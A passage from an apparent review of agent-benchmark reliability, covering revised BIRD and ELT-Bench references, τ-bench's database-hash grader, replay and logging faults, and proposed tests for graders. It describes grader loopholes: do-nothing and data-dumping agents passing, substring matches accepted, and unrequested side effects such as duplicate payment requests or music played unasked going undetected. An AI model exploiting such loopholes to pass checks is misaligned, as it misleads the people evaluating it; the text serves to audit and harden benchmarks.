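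BIRD's team released a revised development set on 6 November 2025. According to BIRD (2025), five doctoral researchers and a group of experienced engineers reviewed every item and revised questions, hints and queries. The team thanked Arcwise, among others, but did not say how many changes were made. *SALUS* (2026) uses a version of the development set that differs from the original in 103 items, with changes to 44 reference queries, 30 questions and 38 hints. BIRD's team expects some ambiguity to remain and plans a setting in which models can ask for clarification.

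The figures of 52.8 and 62.8 percent therefore describe older versions. Scores on the original BIRD development set are also not directly comparable with scores on the revised set.

### When the benchmark makes agents look worse

ELT-Bench tests whether an agent can build data pipelines. Across 100 tasks, the agent has to extract data from files, databases and web services, load it into a warehouse, and write SQL that transforms it into specified tables, 203 in all. A table counts as correct only if all its columns match the reference. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, SWE-Agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 1 percent of the tables right.

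In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) reran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it got 46 tables right (22.7 percent). They then investigated the 660 mismatched columns from 81 tasks. For each column, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a query that would reproduce the reference values exactly, and it found one for 630 of them. Comparing that query with the task description shows what the builder must have intended and whether anyone could have inferred it.

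A data engineer read all the reports and attributed 442 mismatches to the tested agent and 218 (33 percent) to the benchmark. Of the benchmark mismatches, 156 were acceptable answers that the comparison script had rejected, 32 came from ambiguous descriptions, and 30 had reference values that no reasonable query could produce. Benchmark errors affected 67 of the 81 tasks, but only 12 tasks failed because of these errors alone.

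One of the 30 columns should mark the posts of "the most influential user" of a website. The reference marks the posts of two users, each ranked around 306th with a reputation score of 995. The highest score is 87,393. Zanoli and colleagues tried five sensible definitions of influence, and none reproduced the reference.

The team deleted the 30 columns instead of replacing these values with their own. Three engineers had independently written queries for the columns, and any two of them agreed on only 58 percent of the columns on average. The team took this as evidence that the descriptions had no single right answer.

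Repairing the script and deleting the columns raised the agent's score from 46 tables to 66 (32.5 percent). Repairing the script alone raised it to 61, and deleting the columns alone raised it to 50. A second agent's score rose from 41 tables to 66.

The ELT-Bench audit examined only mismatches, so it could find false fails but not false passes. In the BIRD study, the average system lost eight passes after corrections. A similar review of ELT-Bench's matching columns might reverse some of the gain. Tengjun Jin, the lead author of the BIRD audit, was also one of ELT-Bench's original developers and helped correct it, so knowing about such errors is evidently not enough to avoid them.

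### Errors in benchmarks derived from BIRD

Live API-Bench and VAKRA take their expected answers from BIRD, so a wrong reference query can affect which tools they contain as well as how they grade agents. Suppose the reference query for "How many counties have charter schools?" lacks DISTINCT and returns 3. The builder then keeps an endpoint that makes the same mistake, because it also returns 3, and discards a correct endpoint that counts each county once and returns 2. A generator that has seen the reference query is likely to produce the faulty endpoint on its first attempt.

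The effect on an agent's score depends on the tools. With the endpoint, the agent makes one call, gets 3 and passes. A user would get the wrong number, but the agent has chosen the right tool and used it properly, so the score is a reasonable measure of tool calling. With SLOT's general tools, the agent has to work out the answer itself. If it filters for charter schools, removes duplicate counties and counts the rest, it gets 2 and fails, while an agent that forgets to remove the duplicates gets 3 and passes. On such items, the general tools penalise competent agents, just as text-to-SQL does.

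In a chain of questions, as in VAKRA, an error in one answer can carry over to the next. If the first answer is the wrong school, the second call looks up that school's enrolment, and the final answer is wrong even if the second endpoint works correctly. If 10 percent of single answers were wrong and the errors were independent, 19 percent of two-step chains would contain at least one wrong answer.

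No one appears to have measured how many errors Live API-Bench and VAKRA inherited, and the 52.8 percent figure for Mini-Dev is not a reliable estimate for them. Mini-Dev is a hand-picked part of the development set, while Live API-Bench started from the whole set and dropped many questions during conversion. SLOT and SEL leave out nested queries, which may contain more or fewer errors than simple ones. Some defects in Mini-Dev leave the reference answer unchanged, so a tool that reproduces that answer is still right, at least for the original question.

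Measuring the inherited errors would take little work. Jin and colleagues have published a version of Mini-Dev in which they corrected only the queries, and another in which they also resolved the ambiguities. If conversion kept Mini-Dev's questions at the same rate as the rest, about 400 of the 498 are in REST and a little over 200 are in SLOT. Running the corrected queries on BIRD's databases and comparing the results with the stored answers would show how many of those answers are wrong.

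## What goes wrong when agents are graded on the final state of a database?

BIRD's queries only read data, so the tools that Elder and colleagues built from them don't change the database. An agent that works for a shop or an airline also has to change it, for example to cancel an order or move a booking. Many benchmarks grade such agents on the final state of the database. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), WebArena, AppWorld, OSWorld and AndroidWorld all check the final state instead of relying on the agent's claim of success. Auditors have looked most closely at τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, and its successor τ²-bench.

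### How the grader decides

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent under test handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. The agent gets a written policy on matters such as refunds, and tools that read and change a database. Each task has a reference solution that follows the policy.

When the conversation ends, the grader computes a hash of the database, a short code calculated from all its contents. If two databases differ anywhere, their hashes will practically always differ too, so comparing two codes is enough to compare two databases. The grader then resets the database, runs the reference solution on it and computes a second hash. Let D₀ be the starting database, a the agent's actions, r the reference actions and h the hash. The agent passes the database check if

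$$h(a(D_0)) = h(r(D_0))$$

For some tasks, the grader also searches the agent's replies for required text, such as a price. The agent has to pass both this check and the database check.

As with StateForge's targets, the agent can take any sequence of steps, but any wrong or extra change makes it fail because the hash covers the whole database.

The reference solution corresponds to the reference query in text-to-SQL, and the target state corresponds to the reference answer. Trusting a pass therefore requires similar assumptions: the reference solution is correct, the comparison works, and a failed attempt leaves the database in a different state from a successful one.

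### Passing by doing nothing

The last assumption fails when the right response is to refuse. If the policy forbids deleting charter schools and a customer asks the agent to delete Dale, a charter school, the reference solution changes nothing. The target state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that never replies passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested two trivial agents on τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The first did nothing, and it passed 6 percent of the retail tasks and 38 percent of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35 percent. In one task, the customer wants a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and decline. An agent that does nothing also passes, because the database ends in the same state. The second agent printed all the data, so it also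 passed tasks that required only some text from the database. It scored 40 percent on the airline tasks and 9.6 percent on the retail tasks.

τ-bench also measures reliability, using the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. This share normally falls as k rises, because real agents are inconsistent. The do-nothing agent's share stays at 38 percent for any k.

Ordinary scores are hard to interpret because an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks. Suppose another agent scores 50 percent. If it passed every task that the do-nothing agent passes, the remaining 12 points mean it completed only 19 percent of the tasks that require some action or reply. If it failed every task that the do-nothing agent passes, it completed 81 percent of the others.

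A service agent has to be able to refuse requests, so removing the refusal tasks would be a poor solution. SynthAPI's rule that a checker must fail on the untouched database would exclude all of these tasks. A builder could instead require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket, or check that its reply gives the right reason for refusing. Reporting refusal tasks separately, next to the do-nothing agent's score, would also help.

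The successor, τ²-bench, can still reward inaction. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool, which left the database unchanged. It passed because the target state was unchanged too, which is odd for a return request. Either the policy ruled out the return, in which case the agent should have said so, or the reference solution is wrong.

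### The right state and the wrong text

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.6 on 112 τ²-bench tasks and had three experts review the full records. The experts disagreed with the grader on 11 tasks (9.8 percent). The grader wrongly failed 8 of these and wrongly passed 3.

One false fail came from the text check. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls, and the database matched the target. But the grader searched the replies for "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues label the whole set as retail, although this task is clearly about flights.)

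Comparing databases can't reveal this mistake, because the expected text is stored separately from the target state. A query that added up the prices of the remaining reservations would have returned 708, and a reviewer could have read the query's conditions.

The text search can also be too lenient. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench accepts a required number even when it appears only as part of a longer one. If the right answer were 708, replies of 1708 and 7080 would both pass.

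Wrong references are common in the original airline tasks too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found clearly higher accuracy on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The models' confidence also matched their results better on the sound tasks, because a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the reference is wrong. But with 26 tasks, each one changes the measured accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points.

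This 48 percent is a rate of defective tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 9.8 percent for τ²-bench, which is a rate of wrong verdicts on one model's runs.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether only an agent with the relevant skill can do a task, whether passing means the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known flaws. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found problems of the first kind in seven, the second kind in seven and the third kind in all ten. They gave τ-bench credit for correct references because the τ-bench paper described a manual check. But a reviewer who relies on a benchmark's own description of its checks won't find errors that those checks missed.

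### Which step corrupted Chen's labels?

Chen replayed 4,320 archived runs of four agents on 30 of τ-bench's retail tasks, using clean databases. The success rate fell from the recorded 94.3 percent to 65.5 percent.

The cause was a missing step in τ-bench's grader. To compute the target state, the grader runs the reference solution in the same database that the agent has just used, and it doesn't put the agent's version back afterwards. This does no harm if nobody looks at the database again. Chen's own evaluation program, however, graded each run a second time after the session had ended. Here is what would happen if an agent had to record 280 pupils for Elm but entered 28:

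| Step | Elm's enrolment in the database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | 28 | |
| First grading: hash the agent's database | 28 | |
| First grading: reset, run the reference solution, hash again | 280 | The hashes differ, so the agent fails |
| Second grading: hash what should be the agent's database | 280 | |
| Second grading: reset, run the reference solution, hash again | 280 | The hashes match, so the agent passes |

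The first verdict is right, and it is the only one τ-bench's own program uses. The second grading corrupted the labels because it compared the reference solution with itself. τ-bench's published scores don't have this error unless someone produced them with a similar second grading.

Chen couldn't rerun the agents, because the company that served the models offers neither fixed versions nor a way to repeat a random run. Instead, he executed the recorded tool calls again, with a fresh database for each run. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones character for character. Another 137 runs served as a control. They had stopped at the step limit, so the first grading, which would have overwritten their databases, never took place. The replay reproduced all their original labels.

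In total, 1,244 runs changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass, as one would expect from this fault. The agents lost different amounts:

| Agent | Original labels | After replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek's model dropped from first place to third, behind two Qwen models whose scores are too close together to rank. The replay corrected only the database check and kept the lenient text search, so even 65.5 percent may be slightly too high.

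### Runs that were never graded

The grader's reference actions also end up in the record of what the agent did, because τ-bench logs every call made in the shared environment. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found reference actions in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard run from Princeton University. In 58 of these records, the agent made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete reference solution. Anyone who replays such a record credits the agent with the grader's actions. Chen avoided this by using a separate log of the agent's own calls.

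Liu also found that τ-bench never graded many of the runs. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent, Generalist, often sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. The grader ran on 51 percent of Generalist's runs, compared with 98 percent for Tool-Calling, an agent program written for this benchmark.

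In HAL's published results, Generalist is 13 points behind on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. When Liu graded the missing runs offline under τ-bench's rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent, which closed the gap.

Most of this gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads data, so Generalist passed them by leaving the database unchanged. The comparison is still fair because Tool-Calling received the same credit. On the tasks that require a change, Generalist improved from 28 to 33 percent, and each of the 23 rescued runs contained the necessary change.

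τ²-bench avoids overwriting the agent's work by replaying the agent's calls and the reference solution in two fresh environments. This makes the verdict depend on the replay software instead. Liu graded saved runs again under several versions and found three kinds of movement:

- In banking, corrections that the developers had announced moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- In the airline tasks, a new release had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. This reversed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
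- In telecom, the software failed to recognise that an agent had worked without a simulated customer, because it looked for one exact agent name. It rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so the replayed calls to those tools failed. Scores for four files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99 to 17 percent. The program printed warnings about single calls but still produced a score.

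A builder might well want to make the first two changes, but a reader can't compare a score from before either change with one from after it.

### Other solutions and extra changes

Graders face a wider range of outcomes when agents use a computer through its screen. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

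| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Correct solution rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (imitation websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Overall, 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong. OSWorld's checkers erred mostly by failing agents that had found another valid solution. One OSWorld task asked about the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

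The review found no errors in WorkArena, which checks records in the business platform ServiceNow. It included only 24 WorkArena runs, so the true rate of wrong failures could be as high as about 14 percent. It also covered only failures, so it couldn't detect false passes.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looks for side effects that the two benchmarks' checkers miss. Abrich took correct runs and added a change that nobody had requested. In WorkArena, he filled in one extra form field. The checker passed all 36 of these runs when he called it once, after submission.

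WorkArena tries to detect extra changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich ran the check after every field instead, it detected all the extra fields that the agent filled first. It still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled an extra text field, or a field that links to another record, just before submitting.

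AppWorld, a set of imitation everyday apps, has a similar gap. In one task, the agent has to request money from each colleague who hasn't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich sent the last one twice, and the run still passed. The tests match each request to a colleague, so the duplicate shares the original's entry, and no test counts the requests. Duplicates passed in 6 of the 48 tasks he examined. In AppWorld's published runs, real agents sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed attempts.

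Abrich wrote his edits after reading the checkers' code, so his counts show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often they affect agents' grades. The same checkers accepted none of the runs in which he left out necessary work or entered a wrong value.

A hash of the whole database would have caught both the duplicate request and the extra field, but it rejects every valid outcome except the one the builder recorded. If the task is to move one of Alameda's two largest schools to Fresno, an agent may choose Birch or Cedar, but the hash will accept only one. A list of conditions can accept both, but it misses anything the builder forgot to list. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) adds a separate check that protected data stays unchanged. Only 45 of its tasks have this check, compared with 529 that have a check on the agent's actions.

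### Tests for a grader

Most of these faults would have shown up if someone had tested the grader as carefully as the agents. Zhu and colleagues, Chen, Liu and Abrich recommend overlapping sets of tests:

| Test | How to run it | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial agents | Run an agent that does nothing and one that prints all the data | τ-bench's free passes, and Chen's faulty second grading |
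| Reference solver | Submit the reference solution as if an agent had produced it | Tasks that nobody can complete, such as OSWorld's battery task |
| Every valid end state | Store several target states, or test only what they have in common | The valid solutions that OSWorld rejected |
| Nothing else changed | Compare all other data with its starting values, and count new records | AppWorld's duplicate requests and WorkArena's extra fields |
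| Isolation and reset | Compute the target state on a separate copy, and start each run from fresh data | The overwritten databases and the reference actions in HAL's records |
| Replay of logs | Run the agent's own calls on a clean database and compare every response | Chen's false passes and HAL's ungraded runs |

A reference solver can't replace the other tests. It would have passed Chen's second grading, because there the reference solution matches itself. It would also have passed the flight task if its reply contained the stored text "1628". People found that error by reading the run. To find candidates for such reading with less effort, Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for easy tasks that agents consistently fail.

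Resetting the database matters even in text-to-SQL. Zhu and colleagues point out that BIRD's evaluation neither opens its databases in read-only mode nor restores them between runs. A model that wrote DELETE instead of SELECT could therefore change the reference answers for later questions.

The telecom scores show that replays need their own safeguards. Liu recommends stopping a replay when too many tool responses differ from the recorded ones, and labelling each logged action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. He also wants leaderboards to publish the share of runs they graded. Generalist's entry would then have read "accuracy 30 percent, graded 51 percent", and readers would have known to be wary of the score.

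Chen planted faults in three graders, two from τ-bench and one he wrote for the purpose, to find out how well such tests work. His eight checks detected 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved differently from the original. The three they missed all suppressed their own error messages. None of the checks detected that the text search matched a number inside a longer one.

Repairs have been uneven. Chen's copy of τ-bench now restores the agent's database after grading. An outside contributor proposed a patch for the original in May 2026, but it leaves this repair off by default and doesn't remove the reference actions from the log. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026, but left the archived records unchanged. τ²-bench's developers now show results from version 2.0 on a separate page of the leaderboard. As of 3 November, they had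 not merged a contributor's fix for the telecom error.

Abrich repaired copies of both checkers he had studied. For AppWorld, he added one test to each of the two affected groups of tasks. One test counts new payment requests, and the other counts songs added to a queue. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither the original nor the new tests detected.
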